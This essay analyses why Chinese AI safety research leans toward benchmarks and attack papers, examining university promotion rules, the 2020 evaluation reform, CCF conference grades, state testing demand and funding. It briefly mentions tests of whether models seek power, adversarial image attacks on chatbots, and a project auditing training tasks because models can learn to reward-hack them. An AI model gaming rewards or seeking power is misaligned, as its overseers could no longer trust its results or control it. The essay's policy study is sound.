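But SuperCLUE's safety benchmark lapsed almost as quickly, and professors' promotion incentives can't explain that, because SuperCLUE is not a university. Its staff evidently had the time and skills to maintain the benchmark, since they were posting updates to their others about once a week. They may have decided that their audience cared more about which model was most capable.

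At the end of 2024, CAICT, a government-affiliated think tank, tested seven language models and nine models that also handle other media, such as images, against various attacks. The first round covered subjects such as power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but the results published in May 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

Ding later read the first half of CAICT's 2025 safety report. He wrote in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that this half cited the benchmark only for hallucination, where all fifteen models had rates above 10%. But CAICT has kept testing, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation for companies to register for a new round.

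So a university's evaluation rules might explain one of the two lapses, and the benchmark that survived belongs to an institute with a continuing interest in testing. Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh. He might have missed some updates, and developers can run a published test on their own models without help from its makers. He also did not check foreign benchmarks, which may lapse just as often.

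### Demand from the state

Chinese researchers may write safety benchmarks because the state wants tests. China requires developers to test consumer AI products before release. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia's chief executive, presented this as stronger than any American requirement at the time. Voluntary standards add to the demand. In April 2026, the national committee for cybersecurity standards included agent safety, guardrails and personal information protection in its priorities for the year, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). In July, Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported that the authorities had begun to build their own benchmark, which addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

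If official demand is the main cause, the subjects of Chinese benchmarks should follow the regulators' concerns, new tests should appear soon after new rules, and someone should be updating the tests as companies release new products. University evaluation gives no reason to expect any of this. For example, a department that rewards NeurIPS papers gives the same credit for a benchmark on chemical weapons as for one on forbidden political content.

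The demand explanation fits CAICT's quarterly tests well but Flames only loosely. Flames covers Chinese values such as harmony as well as ordinary harmlessness, which should interest a Chinese regulator, but testing for Chinese values was also an obvious gap to fill for anyone who needed a new idea for a paper.

Other benchmarks fit this explanation less well. SALAD-Bench, also from Shanghai AI Lab, has more than 200 questions on dangers such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. OpenEval, from a group at Tianjin University, tests whether models seek power or are self-aware. Both appeared by spring 2024, and their subjects seem closer to the international debate about advanced AI than to the checks a company needs before it launches a chatbot. That difference has since narrowed because China's national standards now address catastrophic risks, including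 loss of control.

Research on AI agents is harder to interpret. In 2026 a Chinese standards body published a 90-page report that described 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards. Concordia AI's newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covered the report and also highlighted new Chinese papers on agent security. The researchers may have responded to official interest. But agents were spreading widely by then, and an ambitious researcher would have noticed them without prompting from a standards body.

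A testing requirement also doesn't necessarily lead to publications, because a company can keep its results private. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a survey by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Only 31 had published safety results that the firm could match to a specific model, and only nine had them by launch. This may encourage academic benchmarks, because a university group can measure what developers don't publish, such as how often their chatbots give dangerous advice, and write a paper that people want to read.

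Official demand and university evaluation can also shape the same paper. A state funder might lead Lin to study harmful content, and his contract might lead him to study it with a benchmark he can finish in four months. The grant would also help him at his review. Counting papers on content safety would then reveal little about how much his contract mattered.

### Computing power

Another explanation is China's limited access to advanced chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI industry that is building around this constraint. University groups usually have less computing power than companies, so they might test other people's models because they don't have enough to train their own.

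A chip shortage should affect a tenured professor as much as a new one, and giving either of them more chips should change their choice of projects. Evaluation rules should matter more to the new professor, and more chips would not postpone his review. Theory needs few chips, but its results are unpredictable. A group with few chips and plenty of time might well choose it, while Lin would still have reason to avoid it. The shortage can therefore explain why a group runs few long training experiments, but not why it would prefer benchmarks to theory.

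If a shortage of computing power shapes what Chinese researchers study, interpretability research should be common, because it can be done on small models. Concordia found little of it in 2024, but much of this research uses models too small to be included in Concordia's count. Chinese groups may have done plenty of interpretability work that the count missed, so the low figure is weak evidence against the computing explanation.

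Shanghai AI Lab has state backing and is a major part of the city's AI industry, so it probably has more computing power than most university groups. It has trained models with safety in mind, including SafeWork-R1, and has also produced well-known benchmarks. A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for those benchmarks. University promotion rules are also unlikely to be the only reason, because the lab is not a university, although its co-authors at places like Fudan may be subject to them.

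### Skills from security and computer vision

Before they studied chatbots, many researchers looked for small changes to an image that would make a vision system misread it. It is easy to move from that work to attacks on chatbots that accept images. In one example from Concordia's 2024 report, researchers from Tsinghua University and the AI security company RealAI tested how well two leading chatbots, Bard and GPT-4V, withstood manipulated images. The growth that Toner and Acharya found in Chinese robustness research also came before the chatbot boom.

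If earlier training explains the focus on attack papers, the researchers writing them today should mostly have been writing them already, and they should continue after they win tenure. Under the evaluation account, people from other areas would take up attacks when they needed papers and move to slower research once their jobs were safe. Publication records could help separate the two explanations, since they show what each researcher worked on before.

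Existing skills could produce a difference between countries even if incentives were identical. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the safety papers by security and vision groups are attacks, compared with 20% of those by other groups, and that this holds in every country. In China, security and vision groups write half of all safety papers. Elsewhere they write a quarter. The overall shares of attack papers are then:

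- China: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%
- elsewhere: 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

Chinese research would contain a third more attack papers, relative to its size, even though every group behaved like its foreign counterparts. A fair comparison would need to compare security groups with security groups and language groups with language groups.

Matching would not remove the problem completely, because twenty years of counting papers may have helped create the groups and research traditions that now look independent of the rules. A laboratory that published well at the grade A security conferences could hire more people and train more students, who then set up similar laboratories, much as in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

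A group's background doesn't fully determine what it studies. Concordia highlighted a computer vision laboratory at Peking University that had done interpretability research, although a lab with that background might seem likely to write attack papers. Its members found that they could read a language model's representation of what someone believes from the model's internal activity.

### Money for conceptual work

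Some safety research consists mainly of argument, for example about what it would mean to control a system more capable than its developers. In the United States and Britain, philanthropists pay some people to do this work full time outside universities. China has much less of this funding. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". According to EconoTimes, he argued that scarce philanthropy and nonprofit rules push people toward established institutions, while commercial safety firms depend on paying customers.

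Chinese law makes foreign money harder to use. A foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or run temporary activities through a Chinese partner and pass the funds through the partner's bank account. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but the figures do not separate AI safety from other fields, so EconoTimes cautions that nobody knows how much independent groups receive.

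The funding explanation is mainly about work outside universities. If it is right, a new Chinese foundation for conceptual research could lead to more such research within a few years, even if every university kept its promotion rules. If evaluation is the bigger obstacle, the foundation would attract retired professors and people without academic ambitions, but someone in Lin's position would still hesitate, because even an excellent essay might count for nothing at his review.

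Of the 28 key safety groups on Concordia's 2026 list, 20 are at universities. This fits Corvino's account of a field with few independent posts. It also means evaluation rules could affect most of the leading groups, so the figure supports both explanations about equally.

Some Chinese academics do write conceptual papers. In 2021, Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, and six colleagues wrote one on the risks of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most tasks. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls it one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of the subject, but also rambling and sometimes confused. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, co-wrote a paper that arranges safety techniques in levels, from rough alignment to systems that reflect on their own values. Both men lead or have led major research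 institutes. Senior people can spend time on a paper that earns no credit, so these examples don't show whether a junior researcher could do the same.

### The same pressure abroad

American and European researchers also need papers, often before a tenure decision, and they submit to the same conferences. If ordinary academic competition is enough to make people write benchmarks, Chinese and foreign universities should produce them at about the same rate.

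If Chinese evaluation rules push researchers toward quickly publishable work, benchmarks and attacks should make up a larger share of safety papers in China than elsewhere, especially among people who need a fixed number of CCF papers by a fixed date. Testing this requires counts from other countries too. If someone found 40 benchmarks and attacks among 100 safety papers from Chinese universities, that alone would not show that the CCF list was responsible, because the same count at American universities might also be 40, or even 50.

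Even equal shares would not prove that Chinese rules had no effect. The rules might push Chinese researchers toward benchmarks while some other pressure, such as competition for jobs at AI companies, pushed Americans in the same direction. Comparing researchers across Chinese departments would avoid part of this problem. Some departments accept only grade A papers and others accept a wider range of work, but their staff face the same regulators, chip shortages and funders.

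### Researchers' own reasons

Direct accounts of why Chinese safety researchers chose their topics are hard to find. The closest evidence is public statements by senior scientists. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines statements by three of these scientists, none of whom attributes his interest to publication rules.

Zhou has often complained that work on safety lags behind work on capabilities, and argues that the two should advance at the same rate. He has put resources behind this view, and his laboratory is among the most active in Chinese safety research. Huang wants faster work on defences, which he compares to building stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. Yet the Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs, has produced little safety research. A scientist's stated concern therefore seems to be a poor guide to what his institute will study.

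Researchers can also have intellectual reasons to write attack papers. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, has long argued that systems that learn from data lack robustness and are hard to explain or control, and that a new generation of AI must overcome these faults. Someone who believes this has good reason to demonstrate the faults, whatever their university rewards. Zhang also has a commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems.

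The essay calls it plausible that some Chinese experts speak or publish on safety largely to place themselves among the world's farsighted scientists, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. This is a guess about their motives, and the essay offers no interviews to support it. Still, researchers may care more about their reputation abroad than about evaluation points at home, a possibility the incentive argument leaves out. Such researchers might gain more from a widely discussed essay than from another conference paper.

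Younger people outside universities have described a more practical choice of research. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) write that their safety community plans to check the training tasks that data vendors sell to Chinese AI companies, because a model can learn to cheat on a badly designed task. They chose this partly because they saw direct interest from the companies, whose employees often take their courses. They hope to move on to more ambitious alignment work later.

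Their reasoning supports the idea that researchers follow demand, though here the demand comes from companies instead of regulators. They also describe a staff shortage, estimating that each of the main Chinese developers has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. Based on conversations with employees, they report that project leads prefer to have senior researchers work on making models more capable.

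The famous scientists have secure careers, and the community organisers are building something outside the university system, so neither group is in Lin's position. Assistant professors in their fourth or fifth year and doctoral students who still need a paper could say the most about evaluation. They also have the most to lose by telling an interviewer that they chose a benchmark because they could finish it in time.

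## What did the 2020 reform and its successors change in the rules?

Since 2018, the Chinese government has repeatedly told universities to rely less on counting papers. Its most important instructions, issued in 2020, restrict the use of SCI papers and ban cash bonuses for publishing, but leave departments a good deal of freedom to reward papers at top conferences.

### Two versions of the five onlys

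In July 2018, the central offices of the Communist Party and the government issued a guideline on evaluating research projects, people and institutions. They wanted fewer assessments and better methods by 2020, according to Xinhua's *China streamlines evaluation of scientific research* (2018). President Xi Jinping complained to leading scientists that year that evaluators still relied on papers, professional titles and degrees alone. The education ministry quoted this complaint in *破除高等学校论文“SCI 至上” 树立正确评价导向* (2020), a set of answers to journalists about the later reform.

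That autumn, the science ministry and several other bodies began a campaign against four "onlys", as the slides *The new research assessment reforms in China* describe. These were judging people only by papers, professional titles (academic ranks such as associate professor), degrees or awards. The education ministry's notice to universities added talent titles as a fifth. The 2020 documents also refer to "five onlys", but their list is different.

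| Version | The five criteria |
|---|---|
| 2018 research campaign | Papers, talent titles, professional titles, degrees, awards |
| 2020 education documents | Papers, talent titles, exam scores, school progression rates, diplomas |

The second list comes from a speech Xi gave at a national education conference, and it covers schools as well as universities. Both lists include papers and talent titles but not grants, although lacking a grant can end a career under a contract like Cheng Jian's.

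### The February 2020 documents

On 18 February 2020, the education and science ministries issued ten points on the use of SCI indicators, *关于规范高等学校 SCI 论文相关指标使用 树立正确评价导向的若干意见* (2020). The indicators were the number of SCI papers, their citations, journal impact factors and rankings based on such figures. The ministries wrote that these indicators had become central to promotion, funding and university rankings, and that some academics now treated them as the purpose of research.

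The ministries used stronger wording for some practices than for others. The education ministry explained that "must not" meant a ban, while "not advisable" gave universities some discretion because universities and their disciplines differ so much.

| Practice | The ministries' position |
|---|---|
| Allocating resources directly by SCI indicators | Banned |
| Rewarding staff or departments directly for SCI indicators | Universities must stop |
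| Making SCI papers a precondition for hiring | Universities should not do it |
| Using SCI indicators as the direct basis for promotion | Universities should not do it |
| Setting SCI targets in performance and contract reviews | Not advisable |
| Requiring SCI papers for a degree | Not advisable |

Lin's contract review and Mei's degree both come under the weaker wording. The ministry's official objected to fixed university-wide rules for degrees, but he thought it reasonable for departments and supervisors in some basic disciplines to require papers as part of a student's training. He also said that it was wrong to conclude evaluators would stop looking at papers, and that the reform was certainly not against publishing them.

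The ten points don't mention conferences, so a department that required two CCF-A conference papers from Lin would not be setting an SCI target and could keep its rule without violating the document's wording. The rule would be harder to reconcile with the document's purpose. For basic research, the ministries told evaluators to judge a paper by its originality and scientific value rather than by its journal, and the same reasoning applies to a conference.

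Universities in the Double First-Class programme had until 31 July 2020 to revise their rules and report back. Other universities could adapt the instructions to their own circumstances. The education ministry said it would carry out inspections, and it threatened to publicly criticise universities that refused to change and hold their leaders responsible.

The science ministry issued its own measures, *关于破除科技评价中“唯论文”不良导向的若干措施（试行）* (2020), a day before the ten points. They targeted only-papers evaluation (*wei lunwen*), the practice of judging people mainly by the number and venue of their papers. The measures began as a one-year trial and apply mainly to evaluations that the state runs, such as those for national research programmes, major laboratories, central research institutes and science prizes.

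For applied research and technology development, the ministry told officials not to use papers when selecting projects or judging results, or to ask applicants to list them. Officials should consider products such as software, scientific data and technical reports. This could help with the maintenance problem described earlier. If Lin's medical benchmark were part of an applied national project, he could present the repaired version as a result without first getting it accepted at another conference. But his university could still ask for papers when it reviewed his contract.

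For basic research, the ministry adopted the representative-work system, in which experts assess a few selected works instead of counting all of them. A project can submit up to five papers, as can a candidate for the national natural science prize. A research team applying to the ministry's talent scheme can submit up to ten. A national laboratory can submit up to 20 per evaluation period, and a basic research institute up to 40.

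The measures also forbid universities and institutes from tying bonuses to paper counts or impact factors. Anyone who uses national programme money to reward publication must return that money and the project's remaining funds. The ministry can stop an offending institution from charging publication costs to national programmes until it corrects the problem.

### How top conferences became "high-quality"

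In the same measures, the science ministry encouraged researchers to publish "three types of high-quality papers":

- papers in Chinese journals with international influence
- papers in top or important international journals
- papers presented at top academic conferences in China or abroad

The list for the first type comes from a state scheme for improving Chinese journals. For the other two, each institution's academic committee chooses the venues, and the ministry asked committees to keep their lists short and selective.

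A NeurIPS paper can therefore qualify as high-quality because of where it appeared. The ministry did not mention the CCF, and a committee could write its own list or add a conference that suits safety research better. But the CCF's grade A conferences are the obvious choice in computing, since there are few of them and the CCF has already debated which to include. The ministry was trying to stop evaluators from judging papers by venue, but it gave institutions a reason to maintain lists of approved venues.

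The ministry referred to papers that authors "report" at a conference, which suggests a talk. Most authors at the big machine learning conferences present a poster instead, so a committee that read the word literally could exclude their papers. The degree rules described earlier don't make this distinction.

Evaluators may give extra weight to results labelled high-quality: up to 10% for some academic influence or practical effect, up to 30% for important influence that advances a field, and up to 50% for work already in use that has made an important contribution to the economy, society or national security. Whoever runs the evaluation sets the actual figures. A much-discussed attack paper might qualify for the first level, and a training method that many other groups build on might qualify for the second. A safety test might reach the third if hospitals relied on it to keep dangerous chatbots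 away from patients.

Officially, the ministry values influence well above venue, but Lin may have little besides the venue to offer at his mid-term review.

Researchers can also charge publication costs to a national programme only for representative works and the three types of high-quality paper. If a paper costs more than 20,000 yuan to publish, an academic committee must first agree that publishing it is necessary.

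Another rule discourages computer scientists from relying on conference papers, because at least a third of the representative works should "in principle" be in Chinese journals. If Lin submits five papers, at least two would have to be in Chinese journals, leaving room for at most three conference papers. The rule suits computing badly, but the words "in principle" may allow a panel to waive it. If panels enforce it, Lin might expand two of his conference papers into journal articles, which would take time but need not change his topics.

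The limit of five matters more for the choice of projects. Suppose Lin has written twelve papers and a competitor has written five. Each can submit only five, so Lin's other seven add nothing to his application, and he might have done better to spend that time improving his best ones. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute had the same limit, but it also gave its scientists time and a lenient first review. Lin would face the five-paper limit when he applied for a national project, and perhaps a required number of papers when his contract was up for renewal. He can't risk failing the second test to do well in the first.

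The February documents could therefore reduce SCI counting while leaving the incentive to publish in CCF-A conferences almost unchanged. A dean would now find it hard to defend rewarding papers just for being SCI-indexed, but could justify credit for NeurIPS papers by pointing out that the science ministry itself counts top conference papers as high-quality. In computing, the reform may even have made the CCF list more useful, since departments that gave up SCI counts needed another measure.

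### The October plan and talent titles

In October 2020, the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued an overall plan for education evaluation, *深化新时代教育评价改革总体方案* (2020). It carries more authority than the ministries' documents and covers everything from kindergartens to universities. The leadership planned to make the main changes within five to ten years and to have a new evaluation system broadly in place by 2035.

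For university researchers, the plan bans tying performance pay or rewards to the number of papers or projects or the amount of grant money. This goes further than the ban on SCI rewards because it covers all papers, including conference papers. But it does not mention promotion or contract renewal, so a university barred from paying Lin a bonus for each CCF-A paper might still be allowed to dismiss him for having too few.

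The plan is less strict on promotion. It calls for representative results, better peer review and experiments with longer evaluation periods. Universities can also waive their paper requirements for people who apply for senior posts after a major theoretical advance, a technical breakthrough or an important contribution to society, though few assistant professors would want to rely on that exception. The plan also requires young academics to have at least a year's experience of looking after students, for example as a class adviser, before they can be promoted.

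The limits on talent titles are more definite. Universities and officials may not require a title for leading a project, winning promotion or receiving an award, or include a space for one on application forms. They should base pay on actual contributions and not simply attach money to a title. Evaluators of disciplines are to credit research to the institution named on it, even if the researcher later moves, so departments gain less from recruiting title holders for their past papers.

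The education ministry followed the plan with separate opinions on the proper use of titles, and the funding agency later renamed its young-scientist grants with a similar aim. But reviewers can still learn an applicant's titles even if the form has no space for them. Reviewers in Lin's field would probably know who had won the Distinguished Young Scholars award, and an applicant could mention the grant itself as research funding.

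### From national documents to local rules

Local governments and universities wrote their own versions. Fujian's science department issued one in April 2020 that repeated the representative-work system. In July, Northwestern Polytechnical University cited both February documents in new rules for evaluating different kinds of research separately. In December, the education ministry extended the campaign to the humanities and social sciences and gave universities until 31 May 2021 to report their progress.

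In 2022, officials went further and began piloting changes to how selected institutions evaluate scientific talent. By September 2026 the pilots covered 123 universities and research institutes under 12 central departments and local governments, according to the science minister, Yin Hejun, quoted in *科技部：在123家高校和科研院所开展科技人才评价改革试点* (Liu and Cao, 2026). Most Chinese universities were not included. Yin did not say what the pilots had found, or how many involved computing departments.

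The Chinese Academy of Sciences' library announced that it would stop updating and releasing its widely used journal ranking from 2026, according to the Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University library's *Notice on Accessing the CAS Journal Ranking* (2026). The ranking sorted journals into tiers, which universities could refer to in their rules. The notice gives no reason for the decision, which may or may not have resulted from the reform. Older editions remain available, and universities could go on using them.

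A private successor, the Xinrui ranking, appeared within weeks, on 24 March 2026. According to *2026新锐期刊分区表*, it covers 22,299 journals and the proceedings of 15 computing conferences. A university that might previously have needed the academy's ranking for journals and the CCF's for conferences can now use one list for both.

The new ranking also shows how much a journal's tier can depend on who compiles the list. Compared with the academy's 2025 ranking, the *Journal of the ACM*, one of the most respected journals in theoretical computing, fell from the second tier to the third, while *AI & Society*, which publishes arguments about AI's effects on people and institutions, rose from the third to the second. Researchers might therefore earn more than before for the same essay on AI risk and less for the same difficult proof.

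National policy now puts more emphasis on teaching. Wu (2026), in *大学分类评价重新定义好老师*, reports that the State Council's education plan for 2026–2030 makes success in educating students a central consideration in promotion. The plan also calls for evaluating universities by the quality of their graduates, their research and their service to society. Fudan University's tenure-track contracts already assign 40% of an academic's duties to educating students. Fudan has also changed the ratio of teaching to research from 1:1 to 2:1 when distributing one type of performance pay.

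Zhejiang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University have added separate promotion routes for people who turn research into products. The Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences has started to consider how well seeds survive and how long researchers spend on field trials when evaluating researchers. Similar measures for AI safety might be how many developers fixed a fault that a researcher reported, or how long a group kept a test up to date. Either would reward work that the CCF list does not cover.

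### More time for some researchers

Two leading universities have schemes that directly address short deadlines. Tsinghua's Dushi plan gives young academics in basic research stable support for up to nine years, with no fixed targets for papers or projects. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has set up an institute that offers ten-year contracts. Wu mentions both schemes but doesn't say how many people they support or how the universities choose them.

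Lin's four-year study of honesty training would fit easily into nine years. If he joined the plan at 31 and the study failed, he would be 35 and still have five years for something else. Tsinghua would have to accept the study as basic research, which is plausible for a study of how models learn but less plausible for a safety tool.

The plan can't postpone Lin's other deadlines. Two years before his support ran out, he would turn 38, which is near or past the age limits for the Excellent and Young Changjiang titles. Mei would still have to meet her programme's standard for a doctorate. If their university had a fixed paper requirement, a supervisor with nine years for his own research could still need to find his students work they could publish in two.

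Tongji, by contrast, has decided to review tenured staff every six years, so some academics may get more time early in their careers but less security later.

### Who judges when nobody counts?

In making the case for reform, the education ministry compared the SCI to a library's card catalogue, which helps scientists find and follow research. Being indexed does not make a paper good. Citations measure how much attention a paper receives, and the most-cited papers are often on fashionable topics. The ministry also argued that papers are a poor measure of new technology or of research put to practical use.

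These arguments apply to safety research too. For example, a developer who removes a serious fault may publish nothing. Wu also complains that paper counts encouraged academics to choose quick projects that would lead to publications, and hid the contributions of team members who were neither first nor corresponding authors.

Some researchers thought the change was overdue. Yuan (2020), in *Cited papers outdated way to evaluate researchers*, welcomed it and wrote that SCI counts had lost importance long ago at the top universities, including his own, USTC, and that "SCI worship" was more common elsewhere. If he is right, the February documents required the least change at the universities that do much of China's leading AI research, though USTC students still need graded papers for a doctorate.

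Critics of the reform mostly accept that counting has faults, but ask what will replace it. According to Liu, sceptics feared that the ministries would destroy an objective indicator without providing a better one. Liu wanted universities to use SCI figures more carefully, not abandon them. Chen Yunwei and Zhang Zhiqiang (2020) similarly argued that the old standard is easy to break and that the hardest part is establishing a new one.

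The official alternative to metrics is peer judgement, which takes a lot of time. If a panel has 40 candidates with five papers each, a reviewer who spends an hour on every paper needs 200 hours, or five full working weeks. Looking up 200 CCF grades takes an afternoon. The ministries asked organisers to give reviewers a reasonable workload and enough time, but a busy professor may still look at the venue first, especially if the paper is outside their specialism.

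Favouritism is a more serious worry. If applicants believe, as Cheng Jian did, that it helps to have a former supervisor on the panel, they have reason to spend time on connections. A CCF-A paper offers some protection, because reviewers at the main machine learning conferences don't officially know who wrote it. A researcher from an ordinary university who has no influential friends could reasonably prefer a crude count of papers to a committee's opinion.

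The ministries evidently foresaw some of this. They told experts with a personal interest to withdraw, and suggested that organisers record how well reviewers judge and how much people trust them. Withdrawal is harder to manage in a small field, where the leaders of China's main safety groups probably meet often as co-authors, former students or rivals. If a panel excluded everyone close to Lin, the remaining reviewers might know little about alignment and rely on the conference's reputation. Including reviewers from abroad would enlarge the pool, but they might be harder to recruit and less familiar with what a Chinese university needs.

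Universities can also turn the new criteria into another points system. Zhang Duanhong, who studies higher education at Tongji, told Wu that the emphasis on teaching could produce another "form-filling project" if universities did not work out how to evaluate it properly. Ding Yan of Fudan said academics hoped for an end to systems that award them points for each task. If Lin's department gave him three points for a class, five for a patent and ten for a NeurIPS paper, it would have broadened its criteria, as the reformers wanted, but it would still be judging him by his points total.

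## Do researchers change what they publish when the rules change?

The 2020 reform reached every Chinese university within a few months, which left no obvious comparison group for measuring its effects. Rules about individual journals and conferences are easier to study because they take effect on a known date and don't apply to other venues. Several such rules changed in 2026, including the China Computer Federation's grades for IJCAI and ICLR.

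### Publishing after the 2020 reform

In *The New Research Assessment Reform in China and Its Implementation*, Zhang and Sivertsen (2020) expected difficulties from the start. They described indicators based on Web of Science as an "evaluation currency" that worked at every level of the system. The ministries withdrew these indicators and gave universities a few months to replace them on their own. Zhang and Sivertsen wanted a national list of journals and a shared database covering papers, inventions, teaching materials and advice to government. They asked how panels would compare such achievements without something like this.

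*China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) looked for effects about eighteen months after the reform and found no immediate change in how Chinese researchers published. Web of Science indexed 590,649 papers by Chinese researchers in 2020, more than in any earlier year. All 31 provincial-level governments had responded to the ministries, but 15 only forwarded the national documents. The other 16 wrote their own, none of which named an alternative to the SCI. Some universities had replaced cash for each paper with points, which they converted into pay at the end of the year.

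The record total is weak evidence that the reform failed. Researchers must have started many of those papers before February 2020, and universities needed several months to revise their rules. The total also depends on how many researchers China employs and how many journals the database covers. The ministries never asked for fewer papers, so output could have risen even if every university had followed their instructions. The provincial documents are better evidence because they suggest many universities received little practical help in replacing the SCI. Shu told Times Higher Education, in *China's promised research reform 'little more than PR exercise'*, that he doubted the system would change substantially in the next few years.

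Liang, Zhao and Li (2024) later analysed policy documents in *Responding to the new research assessment reform in China* and concluded that research universities' own rules blended old and new approaches to evaluation. *A study on the content of integrity policies and research integrity management* reports that many academics took "not only papers" to mean that papers no longer counted, and that some universities suspended performance awards for a year because they were unsure how far to go. The reform therefore affected some researchers' income, at least briefly, but they might still have needed the same papers for promotion.

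A survey of staff could show whether their departments' requirements changed in practice. *How are the new wave of Chinese researchers shaping up* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) provides a baseline from just before the reform. The survey, launched in June 2019, covered 263 early-career researchers and found that evaluation policy played a vital part in where they published. Respondents welcomed open data, but would share their own only if the evaluation system rewarded it. If safety researchers feel the same, they will release fewer datasets when their departments give no credit for them. However, the survey recruited participants through WeChat, and more than half worked outside the sciences, so it may not represent computer scientists. It also can't show what changed after 2020.

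No study seems to have isolated the reform's effect on what researchers publish, but research on an earlier policy shows how one might. *“双一流”建设对STEM学科科研产出的影响研究* (Yang, Shen and Qiao, 2023) examines the first round of the Double First-Class programme, from 2016 to 2020, using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. Output, influence and quality rose overall in science and engineering, but the quality of engineering research fell. In biology, the share of high-quality papers rose. A national average can therefore hide opposite effects in different fields, and computing could differ from both. The programme also brought money and prestige, so the results don't show the effect of evaluation alone.

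The volume of Chinese computing research has not fallen. The Wire China, a news magazine, reports figures from the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes the proceedings of many computing conferences. Corresponding authors based in China wrote 40% of the 40,000 articles it published in 2025, double the 2020 figure. This could be because departments dropped SCI targets and kept rewarding conference papers, but it could also be because China trained and hired more computer scientists.

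### More papers in Chinese journals?

The reform's preference for Chinese journals should be easier to measure than its preference for quality. Favoring Chinese journals also went against a long trend. The number of papers in the main database of Chinese scientific journals had been falling since 2010, according to Shu and colleagues, and in 2019, for the first time, Chinese researchers published more papers internationally than at home.

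Official support for domestic journals has continued. The Chinese Academy of Sciences changed its journal ranking in 2025 to rely less on impact factors and to favour domestic journals, according to DORA (2026), an international initiative against judging research by journal metrics. China Daily (2026) reports that the National Natural Science Foundation requires at least 20% of the representative papers from projects funded since 2025 to be in domestic journals. If Lin presented five papers from such a project, at least one would have to be in a domestic journal. The science ministry's one-third rule would require two, which is harder for a computer scientist.

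The better-known Chinese journals may not have enough room for everyone to follow such rules. Figures in *China's scientific journal capacity needs enhancement* (Li, 2025) suggest that Chinese journals in the SCI published about 40,000 papers in 2024, or 1.7% of the total. A fifth of the 590,649 papers from 2020 would be about 118,000, three times as many. The real demand is smaller, because researchers can choose which papers to call representative and can use Chinese journals outside the SCI. Even so, many will probably publish one or two papers at home to satisfy the rule and send the rest where they would have sent them anyway.

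### When a list names the journal

A warning about specific journals seems to have had a much faster effect than the general reform. On 31 December 2020, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' library published a list of 65 international journals whose quality it questioned. Being listed can cost a journal 70 million yuan a year in revenue, according to Caixin's *The Chinese Scholars Taking On Fraud in Academic Journals* (2023).

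*IEEE Access*, a large open-access engineering and computing journal, was on the Chinese Academy of Sciences' warning list. In the first quarter of 2021 it published 24% fewer papers than a year earlier, and in March 34% fewer. Authors based in China accounted for most of the fall, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *An Early Look at the Impact of the Chinese Academy of Sciences Journals Warning List* (2021). They had begun leaving after the summer of 2020, when the journal's impact factor dropped from 4.1 to 3.7, and they left faster once the warning appeared.

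The warning can't account for the whole decline, since authors were also reacting to the impact factor. But departments use both measures, so either way these authors seem to have responded to evaluation within months. Such lists have become common. *Sorting out journals* (2023) describes a remarkable growth in China in the number of lists of journals to avoid and journals to aim for.

Researchers who stopped publishing in *IEEE Access* may have sent the same work elsewhere. A warning also threatens a paper's value more than a lower grade does, because few departments would want to reward work in a journal that a national institute had questioned.

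### IJCAI's lower grade

The China Computer Federation lowered IJCAI from A to B on its list of recommended venues in March 2026. Chinese authors nevertheless sent more than 4,000 papers to IJCAI 2026, over 60% of all submissions. Leiphone concluded that people may have overestimated the list's influence on where Chinese researchers submit.

The dates make this conclusion doubtful. The table shows the last deadline before each change of 2026 and the first one after it.

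| Conference | Change in March 2026 | Last deadline before | First deadline after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJCAI | CCF grade lowered from A to B | January 2026 | Probably January 2027 |
| ICLR | Entered the CCF list at grade A | September 2025 | September 2026 |
| NeurIPS | A national association refused to recognise that year's papers | May 2025 | May 2026 |

Authors had already submitted to IJCAI when the new list came out, but some may have heard of the change earlier. Leiphone wrote in late August that people had been arguing about it for more than half a year, so the argument had started by February. If the federation posted a draft for comment, as it did in 2013, well-informed authors might have known in January that a downgrade was likely.

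Leiphone also describes Chinese submissions as rising but gives no figure for 2025. Even a rise would be weak evidence that the downgrade had no effect, since submissions to the big AI conferences have been growing quickly. If submissions elsewhere had grown by 30% and Chinese submissions to IJCAI by only 5%, the downgrade might have kept many papers away from IJCAI.

The article also suggests that the downgrade filtered out some authors who only wanted a grade A paper, and left those with purer academic motives. This is hard to reconcile with its first claim, because if such authors stayed away, the grade did influence submissions. The acceptance figures don't settle the question either. IJCAI accepted 541 Chinese papers, about 13.3% of those submitted, while the other figures in the article imply a rate of roughly 17% or more for everyone else. A fall in careless submissions should have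 raised the Chinese rate, but checking this would require the rate for 2025.

Withdrawals would be more informative than submissions. An author who learned of the downgrade in March could have withdrawn a paper from IJCAI and sent it to another conference in May. Many would have had good reason not to, because a B paper still counts in most of the departments and degree programmes described earlier. At USTC, three B papers are enough for a doctorate. The downgrade matters most to people whose departments accept only grade A, and they may be a small share of IJCAI's authors.

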